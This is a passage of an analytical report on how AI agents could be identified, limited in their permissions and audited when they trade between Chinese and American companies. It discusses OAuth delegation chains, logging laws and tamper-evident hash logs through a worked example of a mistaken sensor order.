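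He and colleagues acknowledge the harshest reading of their design: "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that the design is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the tracing authority, but they decline to judge whether Chinese courts do, which is the most important fact about the system's safety. They also concede that a cryptographic scheme would resist abuse better if several keyholders had to cooperate before anyone could learn a name. The state would probably appoint those keyholders, however.

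Cross-border trade adds to the danger, because foreign companies would hold records too. If an American newspaper logged the identifier of every Chinese agent that fetched an article, Chinese authorities who obtained the log could identify the readers, and anyone else who obtained it could ask the authorities to do so. American investigators might use Chinese companies' records in a similar way.

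Two limits would reduce the risk considerably, though neither would protect people from their own government. First, services could let agents read public pages without an identifier and ask for one only when an agent does something that creates an obligation or expense for somebody else, such as placing an order. The system by He and colleagues already allows services to accept calls without proof. Second, the country that holds the record linking an identifier to a person could decide under its own law whether to reveal it, so a foreign request alone would never be enough.

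### Will agent commerce divide at the rule-of-law boundary?

He and colleagues predict that the agent economy will split between countries with strong rule-of-law protections and countries without them. This is because a country with strong protections must not honour tracing requests from a country without them, even when their agents do business with each other, unless the requests meet its own standards of due process.

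The first step is a reasonable claim about what a country ought to do, but it does not clearly lead to a split in commerce. Companies already trade across borders where they would have trouble enforcing a judgment, and they manage the risk with deposits, insurance and letters of credit. The American supplier could ask for payment in advance and not need to trace anyone. Courts and police can also cooperate, though slowly. China and the United States, for example, have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases since 2001.

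The prediction seems more plausible for individuals and small firms that want to stay anonymous. Nobody will give them credit without a way to trace them, and they have little money for deposits.

He and colleagues propose to test the prediction by watching which countries recognise each other's agent identities. The results will be difficult to interpret because, if China and the United States never sign an agreement, weak courts might be the reason, but so might export controls or rivalry.

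### Three ways across the border

**Mutual recognition.** Each government could accept the other's registration providers as trust anchors. In Liu and colleagues' architecture, separate domains similarly keep lists of peers they trust. The supplier's software could then check the purchasing agent's Chinese credential directly, and the supplier could send its complaint about the 2,000 sensors to the registration provider.

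Mutual recognition would suit heavy trade between many companies, but it requires the most trust. American companies would rely on Chinese providers' checks for every agent and would need to hear quickly about revoked credentials. The United States also has no national register that China could recognise in return. According to He and colleagues, no mutual recognition agreement for agent identities exists anywhere.

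**A gateway could vouch for foreign agents.** The Shanghai firm might register its agent with a bank or trading platform that the supplier already trusts. As the gateway, that bank or platform would check the Chinese credential and sign a new statement that the agent belongs to a verified customer. After the mistaken order, the supplier would complain to the gateway, which knows the customer and may be able to hold the payment. The gateway could also guarantee the order for a fee, which would give it a reason to check its customers carefully.

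The IETF's *MACP* (2026), a draft on agents working together, allows a gateway to be anything from a network service to a dedicated machine. A separate management centre issues the credentials, so a gateway that vouched for foreign agents would do part of that centre's job. Its operator would also see who buys what from whom. Either government could pressure the operator, and an attacker who gained control of the gateway could vouch for any agent.

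The purchasing agent could carry a **pseudonymous identifier**, a stable ID that does not reveal its owner, together with the signed name of a contact who must answer tracing requests. The contact might be a registration provider, a software company or a law firm. The supplier would send the identifier to the contact and ask whether the owner wanted 2,000 sensors. The contact would pass the question on and reply that the firm had asked for 200. The supplier could then cancel the order without learning the owner's name, which it would need only if it had to sue.

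The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a file in which a signer publishes its identity, purpose and keys. That file would be a good place for a contact's details.

If a contact ignored the supplier, the supplier could refuse every agent that names this contact, and the contact would then lose other customers. This also repairs a weakness in He and colleagues' system, where a business cannot ban an anonymous owner because the owner can return with a new agent. Returning would be harder if the owner had to find a new contact each time, especially if contacts told each other about customers they had dropped.

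A gateway is probably the most practical choice today for one order of sensors between two established companies, because banks and marketplaces already vouch for human traders. The named contact looks better as a general minimum because it reveals less about ordinary users and doesn't give one company control of the route.

### Agents that never register

Criminals have little reason to register an agent or name an honest contact. Some will use unregistered agents, and others will find a way to register. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, as happened with other real-name systems. In their design, a person who passes the identity check once can link any number of agents, so a gang would need to pay or threaten only one person, and a trace would lead to that person instead of the gang.

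Registration still helps a seller decide how far to trust an agent. The supplier could let an unidentified agent read its catalogue and prepay for ten sensors, but require a verified identifier for an order of 2,000 on credit. As more sellers did this, honest buyers would have a stronger reason to register, and unregistered agents would find it harder to do expensive damage.

Identification will probably help most when an agent makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks an honest company's agent, because in both cases the owner wants to know what happened and has no reason to hide. A hijacked agent's signature remains valid, however, so the supplier should use it to find the owner, not as evidence that the order is safe.

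### The least that two sides would have to share

The supplier and the Shanghai firm could keep different registries, models and privacy laws and still trace the order, provided both sides supported four things:

- an identifier that stays the same long enough to settle a dispute, with room for the number of a running copy
- a signature format that covers the identifier, the contact's name and the content of the order, including the quantity
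- a list of contacts whose keys each side accepts, and a way to check whether a contact or identifier is still valid
- a few standard questions that a contact must answer by a deadline, such as whether the identifier belongs to one of its customers and whether the customer has received the complaint

The owner's name would stay in the owner's country unless a court there ordered its release. Each side would still have to accept some foreign keys, which is mutual recognition on a small scale. But one contact can answer for thousands of agents, so the list would be much shorter and easier to check than a register of every agent. With these in place, the supplier could find out whom to ask about the 2,000 sensors, but it still could not see, before accepting the order, that the agent had permission to buy only 200.

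## How could limits on an agent's permissions hold across stacks?

The Shanghai firm wanted 200 sensors, but that number was recorded only in its own systems. For the American supplier's software to enforce it, the order would have to include the number in a form that the software could read and the sub-agent could not change. Ordinary apps already use OAuth to handle a similar problem, and several proposals for agents build on OAuth.

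### Acting on a user's behalf

A crude way to let an agent shop is to give it the owner's account password. The store then can't tell the agent from its owner, and the agent can do everything the owner can. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that lets software do certain things for a limited time. People use OAuth when they click "allow" to let one app read their calendar in another.

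Engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and the identity company Okta have adapted this for agents. If the supplier used the design that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, the sensor order would begin roughly like this:

1. An employee logs in to the Shanghai firm's identity service, which gives the purchasing agent a signed statement of who the employee is.
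2. The agent sends the statement to the supplier's authorisation server, with proof of its own identity and a proposed rule, such as "allow orders of up to 200 sensors".
3. The server checks all three and returns a link to a consent page.
4. The employee reads a description of what the agent wants to do, and approves it.
5. The server issues a token. The agent attaches it to the order, and the supplier's ordering system checks the order against the rule.

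One field in the token holds the customer's account with the supplier, and a separate field, called "act" for actor, identifies the agent. The supplier can therefore see that software placed the order, and for which customer. The token also contains an expiry time, about 13 and a half hours after issue in the draft's sample, and can include a signed record of what the employee saw and clicked.

Traditional OAuth expresses limits as scopes, which are short labels such as "read" or "write". A scope that lets an agent write orders doesn't limit their size, so the agent could order 2,000 sensors instead of 200. Liu, Zhu and colleagues therefore add conditions in a policy language called Rego. In their example, an agent may add goods to a shopping cart if the amount is no more than 50. The agent still can't do anything the scope doesn't allow.

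A language model may have written the proposed rule and could have misread the employee. The draft treats the model as untrusted and relies on people to catch its mistakes on the consent page, which works only if they read it. Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese technology site, warns that asking for approval at every step would lead people to click the button without thinking.

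### Each grant may only narrow

When the purchasing agent passed the job to a sub-agent, it created a delegation chain, a sequence of grants in which a principal authorises an agent, which may then authorise further agents. OAuth handles a single grant well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. They define the rule such a standard would need: each grant may narrow the permissions in the previous grant but never widen them.

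In the draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, the purchasing agent signs a record of the permissions it would pass to a sub-agent. The authorisation server refuses the request if those permissions are broader than the purchasing agent's own. Otherwise, it adds its signature and issues a token for the sub-agent. The server also limits how long the chain of delegation can grow.

The rule is easy to state if a permission is treated as the set of all acts it allows. Call the principal's grant G₀, the next agent's grant G₁, and so on to the last agent's grant, Gₙ. The narrowing rule is then

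Gₙ ⊆ … ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀

where ⊆ means "is contained in". An agent that works in a foreign stack must also obey the rules of both stacks, so

permission in force = G₀ ∩ H ∩ F

where H is what the home stack allows, F is what the foreign host allows, and ∩ keeps only the acts that appear in every set. For a sub-agent, Gₙ takes the place of G₀. An act includes its circumstances, so an order that a person has approved counts as a different act from the same order without approval.

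Suppose the sensors cost $40 each. The firm's grant covers 200 of them, its Chinese payment provider blocks agent payments above $10,000, and the supplier wants a person at the buying firm to confirm orders above 1,000 units.

| Limit | Who sets it | 200 sensors ($8,000) | 2,000 sensors ($80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 200 sensors | Principal | Passes | Fails |
| At most $10,000 | Home stack | Passes | Fails |
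| Human approval above 1,000 units | Host stack | Passes | Waits for a person |

The quantity limit would have stopped the mistake earliest. If the purchasing agent had tried to give its sub-agent permission to buy 2,000, the server would have refused. If the sub-agent had received the right limit and ignored it, the ordering system would have rejected the order. However, both checks work only if the supplier's systems can interpret the limit.

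The spending limit works without the supplier's help, but its usefulness depends on the price of a sensor. If a sensor costs $5 or less, the mistaken order for 2,000 passes, and if it costs more than $50, even the correct order fails.

The supplier could introduce the approval rule immediately, since the rule doesn't depend on knowing what the principal wanted. But it would miss a mistaken order for 900. The person who confirms an order also has to work for the buyer, because a salesperson at the supplier has little reason to question a large order.

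These limits are little use if the firm gave its agent general authority to buy parts, with no approval step, and mentioned the 200 only in an ordinary sentence. The payment cap might still happen to help.

The narrowing rule also doesn't limit totals. An agent limited to 200 per order can still place ten orders of 200. An agent with $10,000 to spend could authorize two sub-agents to spend $10,000 each. Neither grant would be wider than the parent's, but together the sub-agents could spend $20,000. To prevent this, the parent has to split its budget between them, or someone has to keep a running total. The payment provider is probably best placed to do that, if all the money goes through it.

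### Whose permission counts?

The formula gives the host's rules as much force as the principal's. A shop can write such rules into its software, but the law may not support them.

In March 2026 a US district court ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping agent off Amazon. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order in August. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of hacking laws.

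The decision depended heavily on how the software works. According to Science and Technology Daily, the assistant runs in the customer's browser and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions and never contact Amazon's. The court therefore regarded the customer as the visitor to Amazon's site. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September. The case continues, and the ruling does not oblige Amazon to make its site work for agents. The same reasoning might not protect a purchasing agent that runs in a Shanghai data centre and connects to the supplier directly.

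In unfair-competition cases, some Chinese courts have required permission from both the user and the platform that holds the data. The Yicai opinion article *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026) opposes making this "dual authorisation" a general rule. It argues that the 2025 revision of China's competition law prohibits improper ways of obtaining data, such as getting around technical protections, but does not require a platform's advance permission.

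In the EU, a dominant platform may not be allowed to refuse access to rival AI assistants. According to the same article, the European Commission ordered Meta in June 2026 to restore their access to WhatsApp, after concluding that Meta's new fee had the same effect as a ban.

A field that contains only "authorised: yes" is therefore nearly useless across a border. A token that records who gave permission would be better, because the host could then decide whether their permission is enough under its own law.

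### China's three tiers of decisions

China's Opinions divide decisions into three tiers: those only the user can make, those the agent can make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make alone. In Geopolitechs's translation, users also keep "the ultimate decision-making authority" over what an agent does autonomously, and the agent must not exceed the user's authorisation. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists unauthorised actions among the risks that led to the Opinions.

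The Opinions do not assign particular acts to the tiers. They leave open whether an agent could place orders, make payments, delete files or approve loans, all examples that Geopolitechs raises. Some local rules are more specific. Huxiu mentions trial rules in Shanghai that bar an agent helping to supervise government purchasing from taking decisions that belong to a legally authorised body.

The nearest equivalents elsewhere are OAuth's tokens and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

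| Tier in the Opinions | Nearest match in OAuth | Nearest match in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| User only | The server offers no permission for the act | In most cases, two people must confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it |
| Agent with authorisation | A token that the server issues after the user consents | A person must be able to override or stop a high-risk system, but need not approve each act |
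| Agent alone | A token that an administrator sets up in advance | The same duty for a high-risk system, and no oversight duty for most others |

The match is poor, partly because the Opinions sort decisions, OAuth sorts access to resources, and the AI Act sorts AI systems, mostly by purpose. An agent that rejects job applicants by email will need human oversight in the EU because hiring is a high-risk use. In OAuth, the rejection may need only the same "send mail" scope as a lunch invitation.

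Systems may also differ in who is in charge. OAuth usually requires the account holder's consent, while the AI Act calls for a trained overseer appointed by the company using the system. The Opinions refer to "the user". At the Shanghai firm, the employee who needs sensors, the manager who controls the supplier account and the technician who watches the agents could be three different people, so "the user approved this" might be true in one system and false in another.

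Permission to "order" can allow different acts on different sites. On a shopping site with a stored card, placing an order also pays for it. On an industrial supplier's site, it may create a contract with payment due in 30 days. If Chinese regulators let agents place orders with authorisation but reserved payments for users, an agent using an "order" token would act lawfully on the supplier's site but break the rule on the shopping site.

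A gateway can handle such mismatches safely only by translating each permission into one that is no wider in practice. If the shopping site has no way to order without paying, the gateway has to drop the permission or refer the payment to a person. This protects the principal, but a permission that passes through several gateways may narrow until the agent can't do its job.

Translating limits better between stacks would not settle who pays when an agent exceeds them. Otsuka and colleagues note that the AI Act does not assign responsibility in that case.

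### How far has anyone tested these designs?

*InterSAGE*, which has a corresponding author at Tsinghua University, builds the narrowing rule into an agent's identity credential. The developer lists the most permissions the agent may have. The operator, the registry and the software that runs the agent can each remove permissions from that list but cannot add any. The registry signs the resulting maximum, so a later mistake in policy settings cannot widen it. The agent may do only what is expressly allowed, and when several policies apply, all of them must allow it.

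The enforceable permissions come from a fixed vocabulary that includes reading files and fetching data from a network. Software can easily compare two lists of these permissions. But permission to use the network covers an order for 2,000 sensors as well as one for 200, so a limit on quantity would have to go in a separate application policy, which does not have the same built-in guarantee.

The draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues has roughly the opposite strengths. A Rego policy can express the quantity. But the policy is a small program, and checking whether one program permits strictly less than another is harder than comparing two lists. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also warn that a hostile agent could submit a policy designed to overload the server, and that a token with a long delegation history may be too large for an ordinary web request.

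Neither design has much evidence behind it yet. *InterSAGE* calls itself a positioning paper and leaves proofs, benchmarks and deployment experience to later work. The Alibaba, Cisco and Okta draft has no official standing at the IETF, depends on several other unfinished drafts, and expires on 7 January 2027 unless it is renewed. An earlier proposal, by Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), has a working implementation called *Open Agent Auth*, which connects to MCP but is still in public beta.

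More encouragingly, Okta's Parecki is an author of both the Alibaba draft and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose other authors include engineers at Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. Both drafts extend OAuth, so Chinese and American companies that adopted them would at least start from the same kind of token.

Simpler controls are further along inside China. Huxiu describes an Alibaba Cloud product in which a gateway intercepts each MCP call and checks who is asking, for what and in which circumstances. In August 2026 the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a pact on payments by agents. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026), members must clarify the boundaries of an agent's authority, check what the user intended, and use safeguards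 such as transaction limits. Members include commercial banks and all the major licensed payment companies, so a spending limit on the Shanghai firm's agent is quite realistic, though it is much less realistic to expect an American supplier's software to read that limit.

### What both sides would have to agree on

Least privilege is hardly controversial, and it is one of the ten principles in the Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). The two stacks could keep their own policy languages and legal tiers if they shared a short vocabulary for the most damaging acts. It might cover spending money, making a contract, deleting data, disclosing personal data, controlling machinery, changing permissions and delegating to another agent.

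Each term should describe what an action does, so that an "order" that also charges a card counts as both a contract and a payment. Limits also need units. In the draft's sample token, the consent page reads "Add items under $50 to cart", which could cap the total at $50 or allow fifty items at $49 each. Another example allows an act before 6 pm without giving a time zone, and 6 pm in Shanghai is early morning in New York. These are only illustrations, but two companies could easily make the same mistakes in a real contract.

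Expiry is the easiest part to share, because OAuth tokens of this kind already record it in seconds since 1970, which is the same everywhere. To enforce the narrowing rule, a host should accept a sub-agent's permission only with proof of the grant it came from, or with the signature of a server that the host trusts to have checked that grant.

Finally, a host should refuse any permission it cannot interpret, and it must also refuse a permission if it cannot interpret the limits on it. Under the general standard for this type of token, software ignores fields it doesn't recognise unless an application requires otherwise. This is harmless when the field grants a permission, because the agent doesn't get that permission, but ignoring a field that contains "at most 200" removes the limit.

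A supplier that refuses unclear orders by default loses honest business. Suppose it earns $800 on a normal order and loses $8,000 in shipping and restocking on a mistaken one it has to take back. Refusing unclear orders then benefits the supplier only if more than one in eleven is a mistake. Most foreign orders are presumably fine, so the supplier would be tempted to accept them all, especially as it doesn't bear the buyer's losses. Strict refusal might also lead agents to order through web forms, where the supplier would learn even less about their limits.

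These drawbacks would be much smaller if refusal applied only to acts on the shared list. An agent reading a catalogue can do little harm, whatever else is in its token. If an agent places an order, the supplier could hold it and ask the buyer's named contact before refusing it.

A platform could also pretend not to understand a rival's agent. Huxiu expects some platforms to use security as an excuse for admitting only their own agents. In the draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, a server that refuses a request can tell the agent which permission is missing and where to get it. If platforms also had to identify the term they could not interpret, one that kept rejecting a term from the agreed list would find it hard to claim that it did not understand.

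## What would both sides have to log, and how could the records be joined?

Suppose no limit stops the order and 2,000 sensors arrive in Shanghai, where a manager is sure the firm asked for 200. The number could have changed at almost any point. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, warns that the agent that started a process may not have caused the failure. The cause could be bad input to a delegate, a malicious delegate or tool, faulty communication between agents, or how the agent was deployed. Some of these causes would leave traces only in Shanghai and others only in the United States, so an investigator would need records from both companies.

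### What an investigator needs to know

Eight fields would settle most questions about what happened.

| Field | In the sensor order | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The sub-agent's code and copy number | Which agent, or which of its copies, placed the order |
| Principal or contact | The Shanghai firm, or a contact who answers for it | Whom to ask, and who might have to pay |
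| Authorisation reference | The number of the grant that covered 200 sensors | Whether the agent exceeded its permission |
| Action | Place an order | Whether the agent ordered the sensors or only asked for a price |
| Parameters | Model, quantity, unit and price | Where 200 became 2,000 |
| Result | Accepted, with the supplier's order number | Whether a second order was a repeat of one that had failed |
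| Time | The date, time and time zone | Whether the order came before or after the firm withdrew permission |
| Preceding action | The record in which the purchasing agent passed on the job | Which instruction led to this order |

*Beyond Predictable Paths* also recommends tracking the authentication tokens that tools use. Anyone who read a log containing working tokens could act as the agent, so a company should record each token's serial number instead.

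The eight fields often won't explain why an agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into flaws in the system, problems in its surroundings (such as a vague request or planted text) and errors in how the agent handles a task. It then matches each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. A user's prompt can help identify only problems in the surroundings, while the model's written reasoning can help identify all three kinds of cause. If the sub-agent wrote "minimum order 2,000" before it bought the sensors, an investigator would look for the page where it had read that. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision, so the note would not prove why the sub-agent made the purchase.

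The supplier doesn't need that reasoning to establish that the mistake happened in Shanghai. The two companies could therefore agree on what the eight fields mean and leave the rest to each side's own investigators.

A common format would make the records easier to compare. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one with twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's software version and whether it made the record before or after the action. None of the twelve is specifically for the principal. The reference to the preceding record works only within the same session, so it would not link the supplier's log to the Shanghai firm's. The proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed.

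Bengio and colleagues say that whoever runs the software coordinating the agents in a single multi-agent system should keep its records coherent. Nobody coordinates both the Shanghai firm's agent and the supplier's, so the messages between them have to contain whatever an investigator will need to match the records.

### Who must keep logs, and for how long?

Europe and China both require logs to be kept for at least six months, but the European rule covers few agents and the Chinese rule may not cover the right records.

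*Article 12* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, says high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

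Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the supplier of a high-risk system to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of the company that uses the system. Each has to keep only the logs "under their control", so if an agent runs entirely on its supplier's machines, the user may have nothing to keep. Authorities can see the supplier's logs on a reasoned request but must treat them as confidential, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

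Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, but some systems will be exempt for longer. The amending law, published by the Council of the EU (2026), lets companies keep selling a type of system that was already on the market before the rules applied, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Sharif's draft is unreliable on this point because it gives August 2026 as the starting date and says that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards, which it does not.

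China's log rule is already in force and covers far more companies. The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (CSET translation, 2026) requires network operators to "retain relevant network logs for no fewer than six months". The law defines operators broadly enough to include most companies that run their own networks, probably including the Shanghai firm. These logs cover network status and security incidents, so they might show that a machine in Shanghai contacted the supplier at 10 am, but not that it ordered 2,000 sensors.

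The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies more widely outside China than before, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026).

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 comes closer to what an investigator needs, because it covers both system and user activity in services built on large models. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the framework a standards roadmap, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* calls its contents recommendations, so Bengio and colleagues' description of this as a mandate is too strong.

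The United States has no general federal rule on agents' logs, but some industries face strict record-keeping rules. Securities brokers must keep many trading records for six years, and their electronic systems must either prevent changes or keep a complete history of them. Any company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant evidence.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | Minimum period | Who may see them |
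|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of the system, for logs they control | Six months | EU and national authorities |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Six months | Police and state security agencies, for lawful investigations |
| US securities rules | Brokers | Six years for many trading records | Financial regulators |
| US duty to preserve evidence | Anyone who expects a lawsuit | Until the case ends | The other party, through the court |

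Only the last of these gives the other company a way to see the records.

Six months is also short for a commercial dispute. Chinese law gives a buyer or seller four years to sue over an international sale of goods, and nearly every US state allows the same period for sales. The company that supplies the model may delete its records much sooner. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers could arrange for it to store none. If the Shanghai firm opened the boxes six weeks after the order, the prompt that caused the mistake might already have been deleted.

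### How hashing exposes a later edit

Either company could change its log before showing it to the other. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect the change but does not prevent it.

It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in Sharif's draft, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing "200" to "2,000" gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to produce two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Both sides must write the text exactly the same way, because even an extra space changes the hash.

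The company builds and checks the log like this:

1. It hashes the first record.
2. It puts that hash into the second record and hashes the second record, and so on. If rᵢ is the content of record i and H is the hash function, then hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).
3. If someone later edits record 3, its hash no longer matches the one in record 4.
4. A determined cheat could recalculate every hash from record 3 onwards, so the company regularly sends the latest hash, called a digest, to somebody outside.
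5. After a dispute, the outsider recalculates the chain. If the final hash differs from the digest, somebody has changed the log since the company sent it.

A hash chain makes it awkward for the company to reveal only one record. Each hash depends on the full content of its record, so an outsider needs every later record to check record 3 against the final digest.

A Merkle tree solves this problem. The company hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until a single hash remains at the top. With eight records, the company can prove that record 3 belongs to the tree by revealing the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The outsider combines them and checks the result against the top hash. For a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

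*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes an agent log based on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates that uses Merkle trees. Companies in different ecosystems could check the log's receipts. The document is also an individual draft and was due to expire on 27 November 2026.

None of this ensures that the original record is true. If the Shanghai firm told its sub-agent to buy 2,000 sensors but recorded 200, the digest would only reveal whether the 200 was changed later. The firm could also omit an action, or keep two versions of its log and give their digests to different people.

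Lying about the order would be harder than lying about the instruction inside the Shanghai firm, because the supplier also has a record of the order, while no one outside the firm has a record of the instruction. If both companies' logs contain a hash of the signed order, neither can later change the quantity without contradicting the other's log.

Some designs make internal records harder to fake. Sharif's draft allows a separate gateway, instead of the agent, to write the log, and requires high-risk systems to record a decision before they act on it. *InterSAGE* signs each action with a key that the operating system keeps out of the agent's reach. These measures help against a faulty or hijacked agent, but much less against a dishonest company that controls the gateway and the operating system.

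### Joining the two logs of the sensor order

Suppose the Shanghai firm's log contains these entries, in Shanghai time:

| Time | Agent | Action | Details | Transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | Buyer 7 | Pass job to copy 3 | Buy 200 sensors | 9F2C |
| 10:00:40 | Buyer 7, copy 3 | Send order | 2,000 sensors at $40 | 9F2C |
| 10:01:10 | Buyer 7, copy 3 | Pay | $80,000 | 9F2C |

The American supplier's software uses other names and Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is eight hours behind Shanghai:

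| UTC | Event | Customer ref. | Qty | USD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:41 | ORD_IN | 9F2C | 2000 | 80000.00 |
| 02:01:12 | PMT_IN | 9F2C | | 80000.00 |

An investigator can join these records in a few minutes by matching the shared reference, 9F2C, and adding eight hours to the supplier's times to put the rows in order. The purchasing agent asked for 200, the sub-agent sent an order for 2,000 and the supplier received 2,000. The number therefore changed inside the Shanghai firm's systems, in the 35 seconds between the first two entries, so only the firm needs to search its records for the cause.

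Without the reference, the investigator has to match the order by time and quantity. That might still work if the supplier has few customers and an accurate clock.

Suppose the supplier's clock is 90 seconds slow. The supplier logs the order at 01:59:11, 54 seconds before the purchasing agent handed over the job. Another customer's order for 2,000 sensors arrives at 02:02:11, but the supplier logs it at 02:00:41, one second after the Shanghai sub-agent sent its order. An investigator who matched the logs by time and quantity would pick the wrong order and might blame the wrong customer.

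With the reference, the same clock error is easy to find. The order seems to arrive 89 seconds before the sub-agent sent it, and the payment 88 seconds before. Messages cannot arrive before they are sent, and the two gaps are nearly equal, so the supplier's clock must be about 90 seconds slow.

In practice, the reference should be a long random number, because two companies could easily both choose a short one like 9F2C. The buyer's software would create it and put it in the signed part of the order, and both companies would record it. If the supplier also recorded the sending time stated in each message, it could spot a wrong clock before any dispute.

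### Do existing tracing standards already do this?

Software companies already trace requests from one program to another to find faults. W3C's Trace Context standard gives web requests a header with a 32-character trace ID, which stays the same throughout a job, and a shorter ID for the preceding step. These IDs are essentially the shared reference and the link to the preceding action.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project at a branch of the Linux Foundation, provides software for recording such traces. Its conventions for AI agents set standard names for the agent, model, tool, and tool inputs and results, though the project still classed them as in development in 2025. Some developers also use the trace IDs for auditing. *Agent Audit Log Design*, a blog tutorial, attaches the ID to every decision, tool call, tool result, approval and error.

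The standards are popular well beyond the United States. Microsoft, Google and Amazon support OpenTelemetry in their cloud services, as do Alibaba and Tencent in China. Engineers at Dynatrace, an American company that began in Austria, helped write Trace Context. Apache SkyWalking, a monitoring program that began in China, has its own header format but can also accept OpenTelemetry data. This broad support makes tracing one of the easier things for the stacks to share, particularly since none of the seven parts of GB/Z 185 is devoted to logs.

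However, companies designed tracing to find faults, not to settle disputes, and they mostly use it inside their own systems. To save money, many keep only a sample of their traces, perhaps one in a hundred. A company that receives a trace ID from outside may replace it with its own, which breaks the link between the two sets of records. The header has no signature, and it does not identify the principal or the permission for an action.

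Two companies could fix much of this with a short agreement to pass the trace ID on unchanged (or record both IDs), keep every trace that led to an order or payment, and put the ID inside the signed order. The principal and the authorisation reference would still have to come from the identity and permission systems.

### What the law lets a company send abroad

The Shanghai firm may be willing to show the supplier its log but unsure whether it legally can. Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law (*网络安全法(2025修正)*) requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" in China and to pass a security assessment before sending either abroad. A power company would probably have to comply, while an ordinary factory would not.

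China's 2024 rules on data exports exempt international trade data from the main export procedures if it contains no personal information or important data. The firm could therefore probably send the three entries in its log, which name no employee. A full log with the employee's messages would be harder to send.

Whether the firm can share a log entry also depends on who asks for it. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. The firm might be free to send an entry to the supplier to settle a complaint, but need permission to send the same entry to an American judge.

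The EU and the US also restrict data exports. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a German supplier would usually need contractual safeguards before sending employees' names there. A 2025 US rule mainly restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, so a single order would rarely come near its thresholds.

These laws are a serious obstacle to sending entire logs abroad, but a much smaller one to sending the few entries that a dispute is about.

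### Ways to compare records without exporting everything

Each company could send the other the top hash of its Merkle tree every hour, which would reveal practically nothing about its business. If a dispute arose over 9F2C, the Shanghai firm would disclose its three entries with their proofs, and the supplier would check them against the hash it had received before anyone knew there was a problem.

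The firm might want to hide an employee's name in an entry, but deleting it would change the hash. If the firm hashes each field separately, it can withhold the name and still prove the rest. It should also add a random number to each field before hashing. Otherwise the supplier could hash every name in the firm's staff directory and see which one matched.

This method cannot prove that the firm disclosed every relevant entry. Numbering the entries within each transaction would help because a missing number would be obvious, but it would not reveal actions that nobody recorded.

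**A joint inquiry** suits a rare and serious accident better. Investigators from both countries examine the records where they are stored, and only their findings cross the border. Such an inquiry would cost far more than 1,800 unwanted sensors. Aviation offers a precedent. After a Boeing aircraft crashed in southern China in March 2022, Chinese officials led the investigation, and American investigators helped to recover the recorder data in Washington. Three years later, China had not published a final report. Joint access to the evidence doesn't guarantee that the public, or even the other country's companies, will learn what happened.

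**A trusted third party**, such as an auditor or arbitration centre, could receive both logs and answer one agreed question, for example where the quantity changed. Neither company would see the other's records. This would help competitors, or a customer too small to check hashes itself. But sending the raw logs to a centre in Singapore would still export them, so the centre would need a branch in each country to examine the logs there and share only its conclusions.

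The third party would also face pressure from governments. In China, Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to assist police and state security agencies. Article 32 lets the authorities use information from their cybersecurity work only for cybersecurity, but the law, in CSET's translation, includes no way for a foreign company to check that they comply.

For most orders, exchanging digests first looks like the best choice because it takes few resources, leaves the raw logs where they are and doesn't need a new institution. The two companies have to start before anything goes wrong, because a digest sent after a complaint could be of a log that somebody had already edited.

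### Trade secrets and stolen logs

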